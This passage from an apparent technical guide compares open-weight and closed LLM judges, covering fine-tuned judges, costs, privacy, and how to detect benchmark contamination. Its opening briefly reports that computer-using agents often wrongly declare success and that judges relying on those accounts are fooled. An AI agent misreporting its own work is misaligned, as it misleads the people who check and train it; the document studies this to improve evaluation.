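The judges differed more in their errors than in their balanced accuracies. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 70% of the hard failures and Qwen3.5-397B caught 44%, because Qwen was more lenient, accepting about two-thirds of the hard cases when only 30% of the hard cases were successes. Most judges, including closed ones, were also lenient. Accepting an unfinished task was the most common error for every judge and accounted for about two-thirds of all errors. Judges relied heavily on the agent's own account of its work, so they were often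 fooled when an agent wrongly declared success.

The gap between the group averages was larger, with the 17 closed judges averaging 86.1% and the ten open-weight ones 79.9%. Sun and colleagues attribute it mainly to small open-weight models, but their results only partly support this. Leaving out the four Qwen models with 35 billion parameters or fewer raises the open-weight average only to 81.4%. One of the largest models, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 74.0%, while the newer and much smaller Qwen3.5-27B scored 82.0%. The three models of the older Qwen3-VL series averaged 73.5% and the other seven open-weight models 82.6%, so a model's generation seems to matter at least as much as its size.

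These results are for judges that read images as well as text, and newer closed and open models have appeared since. The results on hallucination are similar. Qwen3-32B came close to the best systems at judging faithfulness, while small local models were worse than closed judges at finding factual errors.

### Small judges trained on GPT-4's verdicts

A team can try to train a small model to judge better. In 2023, several groups did this using training data that GPT-4 produced.

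In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) started with 105,000 questions and instructions from public collections. They gathered answers from 11 models and drew two at random for each question. GPT-4 scored both and explained its scores, once with a reference answer and once without. The researchers used 100,000 of the questions to train judges of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, all based on the open-weight model Vicuna, and kept the rest for testing.

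They also added copies of the training examples with the two answers swapped, to reduce the judge's preference for the first answer. They mixed examples with and without references because a judge trained on only one kind did badly on the other.

Zhu and colleagues report over 90% agreement between their judge and GPT-4, and point out that the highest agreement between people on MT-Bench was 82%. The two figures come from different data and measure different things. A judge that copied GPT-4 perfectly would reach 100% agreement and still repeat all of GPT-4's mistakes, including any biases.

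Prometheus relied on GPT-4 even more, since GPT-4 wrote the instructions and responses as well as the grades. Prometheus scores one response at a time, whereas JudgeLM mainly compares two.

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested whether such judges could replace GPT-4 more generally. They ran JudgeLM, Prometheus and two similar models, PandaLM and Auto-J, on one another's test sets and on tests none of them had been trained for. The table shows some of the results.

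| Test | GPT-4 | JudgeLM | Prometheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM's test set (accuracy) | 84.2% | 82.4% | 54.2% |
| Prometheus's test set (correlation) | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| MT-Bench conversations (accuracy) | 66.9% | 48.7% | 53.2% |
| LLMBar, four misleading sets (accuracy) | 64% to 77% | 23% to 47% | 17% to 33% |

Each small judge did well on its own test set and much worse on the other's. Prometheus beat GPT-4 on its own set, but the correct scores there came from an earlier run of GPT-4, so the result shows only that Prometheus had learned to imitate GPT-4's scores. In LLMBar's misleading pairs, the wrong answer is longer or more polished than the right one. The small judges got fewer than half of these pairs right, so they usually preferred the longer or more polished answer.

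They were also poor at scoring a named attribute. On HaluEval, which Huang and colleagues used to test factuality, GPT-4 labelled 72.0% of the summaries correctly, Auto-J 53.1% and Prometheus 44.5%. Without instructions written specifically for factuality, the figures were almost the same, at 53.5% for Auto-J and 46.6% for Prometheus, so the small judges' labels seem not to have depended on what the prompt asked them to assess.

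Huang and colleagues argue that training on one task and one prompt format turns a language model into a narrow classifier. To test this, they trained DeBERTa, a classifier about one-twentieth the size of the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, on the same data. It reached 81.3% on JudgeLM's test set, almost the same as JudgeLM. Its verdicts were also much closer to those of the other models trained on that data than to GPT-4's. DeBERTa did much worse on Auto-J's test set, possibly because it could read only 512 tokens and many of the items were longer.

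These judges were built on the Llama models of 2023, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a judge trained today would perform. The more lasting lesson is that a fine-tuned judge needs testing on material from outside its training set, with the attribute and prompt the team will use.

### What happens when new models write the answers

Even if the task stays the same, the answers a judge has to assess change as developers release better models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how much this affects judges. They had nine models attempt competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. The four weaker models, mostly older, solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the five stronger ones, mostly newer, solved 42% to 50%. Each test item paired a correct and an incorrect response from the same model, and the judge had to pick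 the correct one.

The researchers trained three open-weight models, of 8 to 24 billion parameters, as judges in three ways each: imitating good judgments, learning from pairs of good and bad judgments, and combining the two. All nine judges had trained only on responses from the weaker models, and they were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on responses from the stronger ones.

Judges retrained on the stronger models' responses were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on those responses than judges trained on the weaker models' responses. Because both judges were tested on the same responses, this comparison better separates the effect of training from the possibility that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. In eight of nine cases, the retrained judges were also slightly more accurate on the stronger models' responses than on the weaker models', which suggests that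 stronger responses are not harder to judge in general.

A retrained judge can still assess older answers. On the weaker models' responses, the retrained judges scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the judges they replaced. Continuing to train the old judge on new responses, instead of starting again, gave about the same accuracy on the stronger models' responses for two of the three models tested, and 3.3 points less for the third.

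New questions lowered accuracy more than new responses did. Singh and colleagues compared the judge's accuracy on new responses to training questions with its accuracy on responses to questions it had never seen. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points. A validation set that reuses training questions will therefore overstate a fine-tuned judge's accuracy on new questions.

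The newer models in this study are largely also the stronger ones, and the release dates overlap. The study covers only pairwise judgments of correctness, so it can't show how quickly a judge of another attribute, such as completeness, would become outdated. But it gives a team a reason to recheck a fine-tuned judge whenever the system it grades changes models.

### A small judge that works on its own task

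Sun and colleagues trained OS-Shepherd, a judge of computer-using agents, from the open-weight Qwen3.5-9B. They collected 321,631 verdicts from strong judges and kept only the recordings on which those judges nearly all agreed. This left about 96,600 training examples, each with written reasons. A second training stage used about 3,100 difficult cases, mostly failed runs that a judge could easily mistake for successes, and rewarded the model for correct verdicts.

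| Measure | Qwen3.5-9B before training | OS-Shepherd-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all cases | 76.7% | 86.1% |
| Accuracy, hard cases | 39.4% | 60.2% |
| Successes accepted, hard cases | 97.7% | 66.3% |
| Failures caught, hard cases | 14.1% | 57.6% |
| Balanced accuracy, hard cases | 55.9% | 61.9% |

Across all cases, OS-Shepherd-9B is as accurate as GPT-5-mini and slightly more accurate than the best general open-weight judges, some of which are over 40 times its size. A 35-billion-parameter version did no better overall but slightly better on the hard cases.

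Much of the improvement on the hard cases comes from stricter judging. The original model accepted almost everything, which lowers accuracy on a set with 70% failures. Training raised accuracy on that set by 21 points but balanced accuracy by only 6. On balanced accuracy, OS-Shepherd-9B is still a little behind GPT-5-mini and well behind Qwen3.5-397B. Strictness can still be what a team needs if the verdicts serve as rewards for training an agent, because accepting a failed run teaches the agent to fail in the same way.

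OS-Shepherd also generalised better than the judges of 2023. Sun and colleagues ran it on three older benchmarks for computer-using agents, OSWorld, AndroidWorld and WebArena, and compared its verdicts with those of hand-written programs that check each task. It was the best open-weight judge on OSWorld and AndroidWorld and close to the leading closed judges on WebArena, although none of those tasks were in its training data.

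OS-Shepherd did not become a good judge of other attributes. Its 9-billion-parameter version scored 49.0% when rating how efficiently an agent had worked and how closely the agent had kept to the user's intention, about the same as giving every run the same rating. GPT-5.5 scored 63.5%. Many of OS-Shepherd's training examples had included both ratings, so training a small judge to rate an attribute doesn't guarantee that it will rate it well.

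Sun and colleagues released the training examples along with the weights, but, as with Prometheus, the base model's own training data remains undisclosed.

### The price of a thousand judgments

For a closed judge, the cost follows from the number of tokens:

cost per judgment = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Suppose a prompt has 1,500 tokens, the verdict has 200, and the provider charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. One judgment costs $0.003 + $0.002 = $0.005, so a thousand judgments cost $5. If the judge also writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, and the provider bills them as output, a thousand judgments cost $25.

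Judging a computer-using agent takes far more input, because the judge reads screenshots and a long record of actions. The table shows prices per thousand recordings, converted from the prices Sun and colleagues report for 1,019 recordings. They used providers' list prices where available and May 2026 market rates for similar models otherwise.

| Judge | Access | Price per 1,000 judgments | Accuracy, all cases |
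|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $84 | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | $45 | 89.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | $20 | 85.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Open-weight | $7.80 | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Closed | $6.10 | 85.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Closed | $2.10 | 86.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | $2.00 | 87.0% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | Open-weight | $1.30 | 86.1% |

Closed models can be cheaper than open-weight ones. Gemini 3 Flash cost a tenth as much as Kimi K2.5 and was slightly more accurate. For a team that pays per judgment and needs no special control over the model, small closed models are often the main alternative to open-weight judges.

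None of these prices matters much at a few hundred judgments a month, but they start to matter when a judge's verdicts serve as rewards in training. Sun and colleagues describe a modest training run of 200 updates, each with 16 tasks and 16 attempts per task. That run needs 51,200 judgments, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8, $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B.

A team with its own hardware pays for processor time instead of tokens. JudgeLM's 7-billion-parameter version judged 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight A100 graphics processors, or 0.08 processor-hours per thousand pairs. At an assumed rent of $2 per processor-hour, a thousand pairs cost 16 cents. JudgeLM saves time by writing its scores first and its reasons only on request. Larger judges need more hardware, but not always much more. Zhao and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on one 80-gigabyte A100.

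These low figures assume that the hardware is always busy. A processor rented all day at $2 an hour costs $48 even if it judges nothing. It is cheaper than a closed judge at $2 per thousand judgments only above 24,000 judgments a day, or one every 3.6 seconds. It is cheaper than a closed judge at $84 per thousand above about 570 a day, provided that the local model is accurate enough to replace it.

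Setting up and maintaining the software also takes staff time. Training a judge is a further expense that the price per judgment doesn't include. Sun and colleagues used 32 H200 processors and the verdicts of the strong judges, plus 800 hours of human labelling for the benchmark that tested the trained judge.

### Confidentiality and control

A closed judge has to receive every question and answer that it grades, along with any reference answer or source document. Zhu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both give privacy as a reason for local judges. Contracts that limit how long a provider keeps the data may be enough for some organisations, but others, such as hospitals or courts, may not be allowed to send the material out at all. (Sending test questions to a provider also raises the possibility that they end up in a later model's training data.)

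Open weights protect confidentiality only if the team runs the model itself. Many people use large open-weight models through hosting companies, which also receive the text. They can still move the same model to another host or their own machines if the service ends or changes.

Frozen weights matter most to a team that compares scores over several years. A downloaded judge stays the same when providers update or withdraw their closed models. But it also doesn't improve, and a fine-tuned judge may slowly lose accuracy as the answers it grades change.

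Having a model's weights also gives full access to its token probabilities, which are required to calculate the probability-weighted score. Closed models vary in how much of this access they offer. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, obtained token probabilities through a provider's interface for GPT-4.1, its mini and nano versions, and GPT-4o-mini. They used these probabilities to measure how uncertain a model was while it wrote an answer, which can reveal factual errors without a judge. The same kind of access would let someone using a closed model as a judge calculate a weighted score.

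Some closed reasoning models offer no such access. At its launch in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview returned no token probabilities and fixed the temperature at 1. A team using such a model has to run it repeatedly to estimate how much its scores vary, and can't lower the temperature to make its verdicts more repeatable. Sun and colleagues found that rerunning judges at a temperature of 0.7 changed 6% to 9% of their verdicts.

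### Training on a closed model's verdicts

JudgeLM and Prometheus were trained on outputs from GPT-4, and OS-Shepherd on outputs from a group of strong judges that included Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all had terms of service that restrict the use of their models' outputs to develop competing models. It isn't clear whether a small judge for internal use competes with a general chatbot, and the answer could change if the team publishes the judge's weights. A team should check the current terms, and ask the provider if necessary, before it collects a large set of verdicts.

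Open-weight models can have restrictions too. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for instance, barred people from using the model's outputs to improve language models outside the Llama 2 family. A team can avoid such restrictions by training on human labels, or on verdicts from a model whose licence allows it. However, human labels cost much more, and the open-weight models available for this purpose may be weaker.

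### The best case for each side

A closed judge is easiest to justify when the task is hard or keeps changing, there is no reference answer, and the volume is small. The town council with the library chatbot is close to this. Grading 300 replies a month at $5 per thousand would cost it $1.50, much less than the staff time needed to set up a local model. Its leaflets are public, so confidentiality matters little as long as residents' questions contain no personal details. The council can also change the rubric at any time, and a strong general model will usually follow the new one.

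A hospital that checks 50,000 summaries of patient records a day is in almost the opposite position. It may be unable to send the records to a provider, it has a source document for every summary, and it wants scores that will still be comparable next year. A large open-weight model is a sensible starting point, because available comparisons show that open models are little or no less accurate than closed ones when the judge is given the reference or source. The hospital also has enough volume to keep the hardware busy. If it later trains a smaller judge for this one attribute, it will have plenty of examples from its own records.

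Some teams can combine an open judge with a closed one. Huang and colleagues had JudgeLM grade everything, then passed the half it was less confident about to GPT-4. They measured confidence by comparing how concentrated JudgeLM's token probabilities were with those of the model it was trained from, which required the weights of both. Over four test sets, average accuracy was 69.7% for JudgeLM alone, 78.9% for GPT-4 alone and 77.5% for the combination. Passing on a random half would be expected to give about 74.3%, so the confidence measure picked out many of JudgeLM's mistakes. If the material can't be sent to an outside provider, the uncertain cases could go to a person instead.

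## Has the judge already seen the evaluation data, and would it matter?

Running a judge locally keeps new test data away from a provider, but the judge may have seen older test data during training. Contamination is the presence of evaluation items, reference answers or human ratings in a model's training data. Most research on it concerns the model that answers the questions, whose scores it can inflate. A contaminated judge causes different problems, and they depend on what it has seen.

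### What may have leaked

| Seen in training | Likely effect on the judge |
|---|---|
| Questions alone | Small |
| Reference answers | Better grading without a reference, except where the reference is wrong |
| Outputs that people have graded | Possibly a preference for familiar text |
| Human ratings of those outputs | Higher agreement with people on the old items than on new ones |

These materials can appear on the web years apart, so a judge may have seen some and not others. In *ICE-Score* (Zhuo, 2023), GPT-3.5 rated how useful pieces of code were as answers to programming questions. It had probably seen the questions, which came out in 2018, but not the human ratings of the code, which came out only in 2023. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with those ratings, slightly above the 0.56 of the best older metric. GPT-3.5 is unlikely to have achieved this by recalling the ratings,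 though familiarity with the questions may have helped.

### Recalled ratings inflate agreement

Suppose a judge recalls the human label for a share r of the validation set and agrees with people at a rate a on the rest. Then

measured agreement = r + (1 − r) × a

If the judge recalls 20% of the labels and its true agreement is 75%, the measured agreement is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.80, or 80%. The same formula applies to kappa as long as the agreement expected by chance stays the same, so a true kappa of 0.50 would be measured as 0.60. On new chatbot replies, the judge has no labels to recall, and agreement falls back to 75%.

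A five-point difference is enough to make a team choose the wrong judge. An uncontaminated judge that agrees with people 78% of the time would score lower than the contaminated judge on the validation set but higher in use. Any correction based on the validation set would also use error rates that are too low.

The formula assumes the judge would have agreed with people on 75% of the recalled items anyway. If it recalls mostly easy items, on which it would have agreed 95% of the time, the inflation is only one point (0.20 × 0.05). If it recalls contested items on which it would have agreed half the time, the inflation is ten points.

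A judge could also benefit without recalling individual ratings. On SummEval, a weak judge passed the alternative annotator test for consistency largely by giving high scores. A model that had learned from a paper that most of the experts' scores were 5s could do the same.

### Recalled answers help until the answer key is wrong

A judge that grades without a reference can benefit from having seen the answer in training, because such judges are more reliable on questions they can answer themselves.

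Training on a benchmark can raise a model's score on it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. On average, it solved 53.3% of the benchmark problems at the first attempt, compared with 42.5% for a version trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. On one mathematics set, the contaminated model also beat a version trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples, by 44.5% to 37.5%.

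If the share of questions a judge could answer rose by the same 11 percentage points, its kappa without a reference might rise by about 0.11 × (0.56 − 0.22) = 0.04. Krumdick and colleagues found a kappa of 0.56 for questions judges could answer and 0.22 for those they couldn't. This is only a rough estimate, because kappas don't average exactly and the two studies used different models and questions.

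Having seen the evaluation data makes the judge less accurate, not more, where the benchmark has a mistake. Suppose the library's leaflet, with its misprinted 1987, is on the web and in the judge's training data. Without a reference answer, the judge may well accept "1987" and reject the true "1978". Checking the judge against the same faulty source wouldn't reveal the problem. If 5% of a 500-question answer key is wrong and the judge has memorised the whole key, it will reject correct answers to 25 questions but appear to make no mistakes when checked against that key.

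Contamination matters less when the team gives the judge a reference answer. But some judges, mostly older ones, override a reference that contradicts what they have learned, so a judge that memorised a wrong answer could keep grading by it even after the answer key is corrected.

### How test data gets into training data

Developers collect training text from the web in bulk, and many benchmarks can be downloaded there, sometimes with answers and human ratings. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) collects reported cases by model and dataset. For Google's FLAN models, it lists TriviaQA, which several studies of judges use, and a 2016 collection from WMT, an annual machine translation competition. For Google's PaLM 2, it lists three collections of summaries.

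Test data also enters through the smaller, more selective datasets that developers use in later stages of training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists openly available datasets of this kind that overlap with test data. For example, UltraFeedback contains prompts from TruthfulQA, and NuminaMath contains problems from the MATH benchmark.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a search, before training, for such overlaps between the post-training data of two recent Nemotron models and 30 benchmarks. The developers used two simple similarity measures to pick out suspicious pairs of training sample and test question. An LLM judge then decided whether each pair was a copy, a paraphrase, a leaked answer or solution method, or only similar in style. It found severe contamination in about 3% of the pairs.

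The developers removed 20,671 samples from the post-training data. These made up only 0.09% of that data, but they matched 1,808 test questions, or 6.0% of those checked, and affected 22 of the 30 benchmarks. The figures don't cover the much larger collection of web text.

Researchers can also hand over test data themselves. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, estimated how much data reached OpenAI this way in the first year after ChatGPT's release. They found 255 papers from late November 2022 to early October 2023, of which 212 had evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in a relevant way.

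OpenAI's policy at the time allowed it to train on conversations from the ChatGPT website, but it said it didn't train on text sent through its API. Balloccu and colleagues therefore counted a paper as leaking data only if its researchers had used the website. They found that 90 papers (42%) had leaked about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets. Most of these papers date from before March 2023, when OpenAI opened the ChatGPT API, but some researchers kept using the website until September, often because it was free.

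The total depends on how the review handled missing information in the papers. When a paper didn't say how much of a dataset it had used, Balloccu and colleagues assumed it had used all of it. When several papers used different amounts of the same dataset, the review counted only the largest amount. OpenAI allowed users to opt out of having their data used for training, but the review found no evidence that any of the researchers had done so.

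In some papers, researchers had put the correct answers in the prompt, either in worked examples or because ChatGPT was grading other answers against a reference. Balloccu and colleagues call this the worst kind of leak. An LLM judge that uses a reference receives the correct answers every time it runs. Even questions without answers may help a later model, since researchers usually include instructions for the task.

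OpenAI's policy allowed it to use the 4.7 million samples, but nobody outside the company knows how many it did use. The policy dates from 2023, and providers can change their terms or apply different ones to different products, so a team should read the current terms for its exact service and account before sending a validation set to a closed judge.

### Had GPT models seen the published ratings?

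Almost since LLM judging began, researchers have suspected that judges agree with human raters partly because they have seen the published ratings. Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, had GPT models score translations from 0 to 100, averaged the scores for each translation system and compared pairs of systems. Given a reference translation, GPT-4 put 89.8% of the pairs in the same order as professional annotators had in WMT's 2022 competition, compared with 85.0% for the best earlier metric.

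Zhuo objected that most of these models had trained on data from before 2022 and had therefore very likely seen some human ratings of translations. *ICE-Score* makes the same objection to the G-EVAL study, whose three rated datasets, including SummEval, came out before 2021.

The objection is weaker for the translation study than for G-EVAL. OpenAI gave September 2021 as the end of the models' training data, and WMT released the 2022 test sets by December 2022. If OpenAI's date is right, the models can't have memorised the 2022 ratings. They may have seen ratings from earlier years, but that would be more like practice at rating translations than knowledge of the answers. For SummEval, the dates don't rule out direct recall.

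SummEval and MT-Bench are still standard tests of judges, and Narayanan reused SummEval's ratings in November 2026. Calderon and colleagues warn that both benchmarks may be in the training data of the models they tested.

Narayanan's results offer a little evidence that Qwen2.5-32B had not memorised all of SummEval's published ratings. SummEval includes experts' and crowdworkers' ratings of the same summaries, and a model that had memorised them all should have matched both sets, but Qwen2.5-32B's scores were almost unrelated to the crowdworkers' ratings. It could still have memorised some of the experts' ratings, which other researchers use more often.

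Searches of arXiv found no direct measurement of how memorising human ratings changes a judge's agreement with them, for either SummEval or WMT, though one may exist elsewhere. Researchers could measure this without much difficulty by training one copy of an open-weight model on half of a set of human ratings and another copy on none of them, then comparing the two copies on both halves.

The nearest case involves reward models, which are closely related to LLM judges and learn from pairs of better and worse answers. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) trained such models on data with prompts that might overlap with RewardBench, a test for reward models. It later cut the number of contaminated prompts from 5,402 to 445 and retrained the models with the same settings, and their RewardBench scores went up.

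So this leak evidently didn't inflate the scores, perhaps because the removed examples were of poor quality. But the leak was of prompts, and according to *RewardBench* (2024), most of the test's labels come from a semi-automatic procedure with a manual check, not from human preference ratings. The case is therefore weak evidence about a judge that has memorised human raters' decisions.

### GPT-4 and the famous films

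An experiment with films comes closer to testing whether a judge recalls ratings it has seen. *Learning Personalized Alignment in Evaluating Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) compares GPT-4's ratings of plot synopses from the film database IMDb with the films' public scores, both on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers also asked GPT-4 to name each film and counted a film as memorised if GPT-4 gave the right title. They then repeated the test with edited synopses, replacing the names of characters and places in one version and summarising the plot in another.

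| Synopsis | Films GPT-4 could name | Correlation with public scores, named films | Correlation with public scores, other films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.5% | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Names replaced | 57.5% | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Summarised | 27.0% | 0.62 | 0.23 |

A synopsis doesn't show a film's acting or direction, so a correlation of 0.68 suggests that GPT-4 used information from its training about the film's reputation. The prompt had told it not to rely on remembered public scores, so that kind of instruction doesn't seem to be a dependable safeguard.

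The table can't show how much of the difference comes from memory. Naming a film doesn't prove that GPT-4 remembered its score, and the films it could name were probably better known, so the two groups may differ in other ways. For instance, the scores of well-known films may vary more, which would make them easier to predict. The groups also change from row to row, because many films that GPT-4 could name from the original synopsis moved to the other group once the names had changed. The study doesn't follow the same films across versions.

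The researchers also showed GPT-4 200 pairs of synopses and asked which was better. With summarised plots, it picked the film with the higher public score in 75% of the 85 pairs where it could name both films and 66% of the 47 where it could name neither. With so few pairs, chance could explain the gap.

A judge that recognises only one of two films may be biased towards it. GPT-4 recognised only one film in 18 pairs of original synopses. It chose wrongly in four of those pairs, each time picking the film it had named. The study reports a stronger tendency with the edited synopses, but those figures need checking because they are larger than the error rates it gives for the same pairs.

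The experiment shows that memory can raise a judge's agreement with people, but the effect could be much smaller on an ordinary validation set. The experiment used a 2023 model and unusually famous material. People have written far more about a well-known film than about a machine-written summary in SummEval, so a model has many more chances to learn how good people think the film is.

### Asking a model to continue the text

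A continuation probe gives a model the beginning of a text and checks whether it can reproduce the rest. Sunkavalli used one in the August 2026 essay audit, because both essay collections are public and ASAP has been since 2012. The procedure had four steps:

1. Select 50 real essays from each collection, and generate 50 synthetic ones per collection after the judges' training had ended, so that no judge could have seen them.
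2. Give the judge the first 150 words of an essay and have it continue at temperature 0.
3. Measure the overlap between the continuation and the actual text, using the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order.
4. Flag the judge if its overlap on real essays is more than three standard deviations above the level for synthetic ones.

The synthetic essays are included because a model's continuation can overlap with the original text even when the model hasn't memorized it. For example, if an essay continues "the river floods every spring" and the model writes "the river often floods in spring", four of the five original words appear in the same order. The model could have written that sentence without having seen the essay.

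The probe covered eleven judges on both collections, and the rule flagged none of the 22 combinations. Amazon had already withdrawn Claude Sonnet 4, so its scores remain unchecked. Sunkavalli concludes that the probes detected no word-for-word memorization, but explicitly does not claim that the judges had never seen the essays.

Balloccu and colleagues point out that probes for memorized text can miss contamination. Some closed models have filters that stop them from repeating long passages of their training data. The probes also detect only texts that a model can recite almost completely, but training on a text can help a model well before that point.

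The probe also tested memory of the essays, not of their human scores, and it would be hard to adapt to the scores. Memory is almost the only explanation when a model reproduces the next hundred words of an obscure essay, but a model that gives an essay the same 4 out of 5 as the human rater may have just judged it well. A probe for memorized scores would have to test for information that good judgment can't supply, such as the separate scores of three annotators who disagreed.

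### Token probabilities and altered questions

Other tests use the probabilities that a model assigns to a text. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) describe several in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*. One averages the probabilities of the least likely tokens in a passage. In "The library moved to Station Road in 1978", most models would predict "moved" and "to" more easily than "Station" and "1978". If a model gives "Station" and "1978" a high probability, it may have been trained on the sentence.

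Another test compares the probability a model assigns to a dataset in its published order with the probability it assigns to shuffled orders. If the model was not trained on the file, the published order should not be favored. The test can detect that a large part of the file was in the training data, but not which items the model memorized. A third test mixes a real item with reworded versions and checks whether the model can pick out the original.

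The first two tests need token probabilities for text that the tester supplies, and closed judges often don't provide them. Open-weight judges do, but a high probability doesn't prove that the model saw the text in training, because the text can also be predictable or resemble many others the model has read. Singh and colleagues cite research that found that methods without access to the training data don't detect contamination accurately.

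Altering the questions also works on closed models. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) became suspicious of Jev, a closed decision model from TypeSafe AI. Jev does not write out its working, and TypeSafe AI lists arithmetic among its weaknesses. Yet on MMLU, a long-established set of multiple-choice exam questions, Jev scored higher in subjects that need calculation (94.3%) than in the others (91.3%). Two open-weight models did worse in the calculation subjects. Qwen3.8-27B scored 74.7% in those and 83.0% in the others, and Gemma-4-E4B scored 54.6% and 69.8%.

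The researchers first moved every answer option to a different letter. A model that had memorised the letters would have failed, but Jev's accuracy stayed at 94.3%. They then removed the question, leaving only the subject and the four options. Accuracy fell to 31.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so Jev hadn't simply memorised which option in each set was right.

Neither probe could rule out that Jev had memorised questions together with their answers. Deußer and colleagues consider exposure to MMLU the most plausible explanation but say they can't confirm it without Jev's training data. They suggest changing the numbers in the calculation problems as the decisive test, because a model that had memorised the answers would tend to give the old ones instead of calculating new ones.

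Deußer and colleagues also had the models score two datasets with published human ratings. Jev's scores had a correlation with the human ratings of 0.55 on SummEval and 0.41 on HelpSteer2, compared with 0.54 and 0.44 for Qwen's. If Jev had memorised many of these ratings and Qwen hadn't, Jev's correlations should be clearly higher. However, all three models may have seen the ratings, so the comparison can't rule out contamination in any of them.

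### Searching the training data

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the test items. Singh and colleagues did this for 13 benchmarks and seven models from two families, Llama 1 and Pythia. They looked for n-grams (sequences of n consecutive tokens) that appear in both the test items and the training data. An item's contamination score is the share of its tokens that match, and items above a chosen threshold count as contaminated.

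They then estimated how much the matches had helped the model:

estimated gain = score on all items − score on clean items

If a model gets 70% of all the items right but only 64% of the clean ones, the estimated gain from overlap is 6 points. The clean items may be harder, though, so the difference doesn't prove that overlap raised the score. The same calculation would work for a judge, using its agreement with people instead of its score.

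Searches that required matches longer than eight tokens, or that ignored sequences occurring only once in the training data, missed contamination that affected scores. Counting only the longest match in each item generally worked better than adding up all the matches, because stock phrases from unrelated pages can make a clean item look contaminated. Singh and colleagues conclude that the impact of contamination has been underestimated in many prominent model releases. Larger models also gained more from contamination where their scores still had room to rise.

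An overlap search can also miss human ratings, because they may be stored in a separate file as bare numbers linked to the texts by an identifier. Searching for a summary's text could find the summary without its ratings, and searching for "4, 5, 4" would match many unrelated tables.

The training data of most open-weight judges is secret, so outsiders can't search it either. Pythia's training data is public, so anyone can repeat that half of the study. Meta never published a complete copy of Llama 1's training data, but several of the researchers worked at Meta. An outsider with the Llama weights could have run only the indirect tests.

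### Fresh validation items

The surest defence against contamination is to validate the judge on ratings that didn't exist when its training ended. The organisers of TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems run by the US standards institute NIST, did something close to this in 2024. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) compared NIST's fully manual relevance labels with three approaches that used language models to different degrees. The organisers published the search topics only a few weeks before the deadline, and no model could have learned the new labels because they didn't exist yet.

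A team that evaluates its own chatbot usually has this protection already. If the town council has two people label 200 replies from last month, their labels can't be in any judge's training data. The judge may have been trained on the old leaflets, but memorized ratings can't inflate its agreement with the labelers. This kind of contamination is mainly a problem for published comparisons of judges and for teams that choose a judge by its results on SummEval or MT-Bench.

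Fresh items also offer a rough test for contamination, since a judge that recalls old ratings should agree with people less on new items of the same kind. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in agreement from 80% to 75% would require about 1,100 labeled items in each set. Even a clear drop might mean only that the new items are harder, unless other judges agree with people about as often on both sets.

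Where new ratings are too expensive, researchers often choose test sets by release date. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used benchmarks released at most one month before the base model. This assumes that the base model's training data ended well before the model's release, which is likely but not certain.

Stated cut-off dates have similar weaknesses. They may not cover later rounds of training or updates based on users' conversations. The relevant date is also when the leaked material appeared, not when the benchmark did. A 2026 test set can reuse questions from 2018, and new questions may have answers that have been on the web for years. Even if a validation set is new, later models may train on it once it is published.

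Rewriting old items is an easier substitute. In the film experiment, replacing names and summarising the plots cut the share of films that GPT-4 could identify from 84.5% to 27.0%. But people might rate a summary differently from the original text. Rewriting is safer for questions with a calculable answer, because one can change the numbers and calculate the new answer.

### Keeping the items private

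A team can also keep its validation set private and run the judge locally, but this can't undo earlier exposure. If the judge's developer collected SummEval from the web two years ago, running the judge on a private server doesn't change that.

Private test sets have their own problems when outsiders have to trust the results. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) discusses companies that rank models with secret questions and their own expert annotators. Some of these companies also sell training data to the developers they rank, so they have an incentive to choose questions that suit their customers. Outsiders also can't check the questions for mistakes. Krumdick and colleagues could find the faulty reference answers in MT-Bench only because the benchmark is public.

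A second objection applies even if everyone is honest: annotators who write training examples and later grade the models may prefer models that have learned to write like them. Bansal and Maini simulated this by using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to stand in for two companies' annotators. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then each compared the two copies on 805 new questions.

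GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred it 39.1% of the time. The gap shows that the choice of annotator affected the result, but it doesn't show which of the two was biased. Because the simulation used language models in place of people, it is better evidence about preference leakage, where LLM judges grade models trained on their own outputs, than about human experts.

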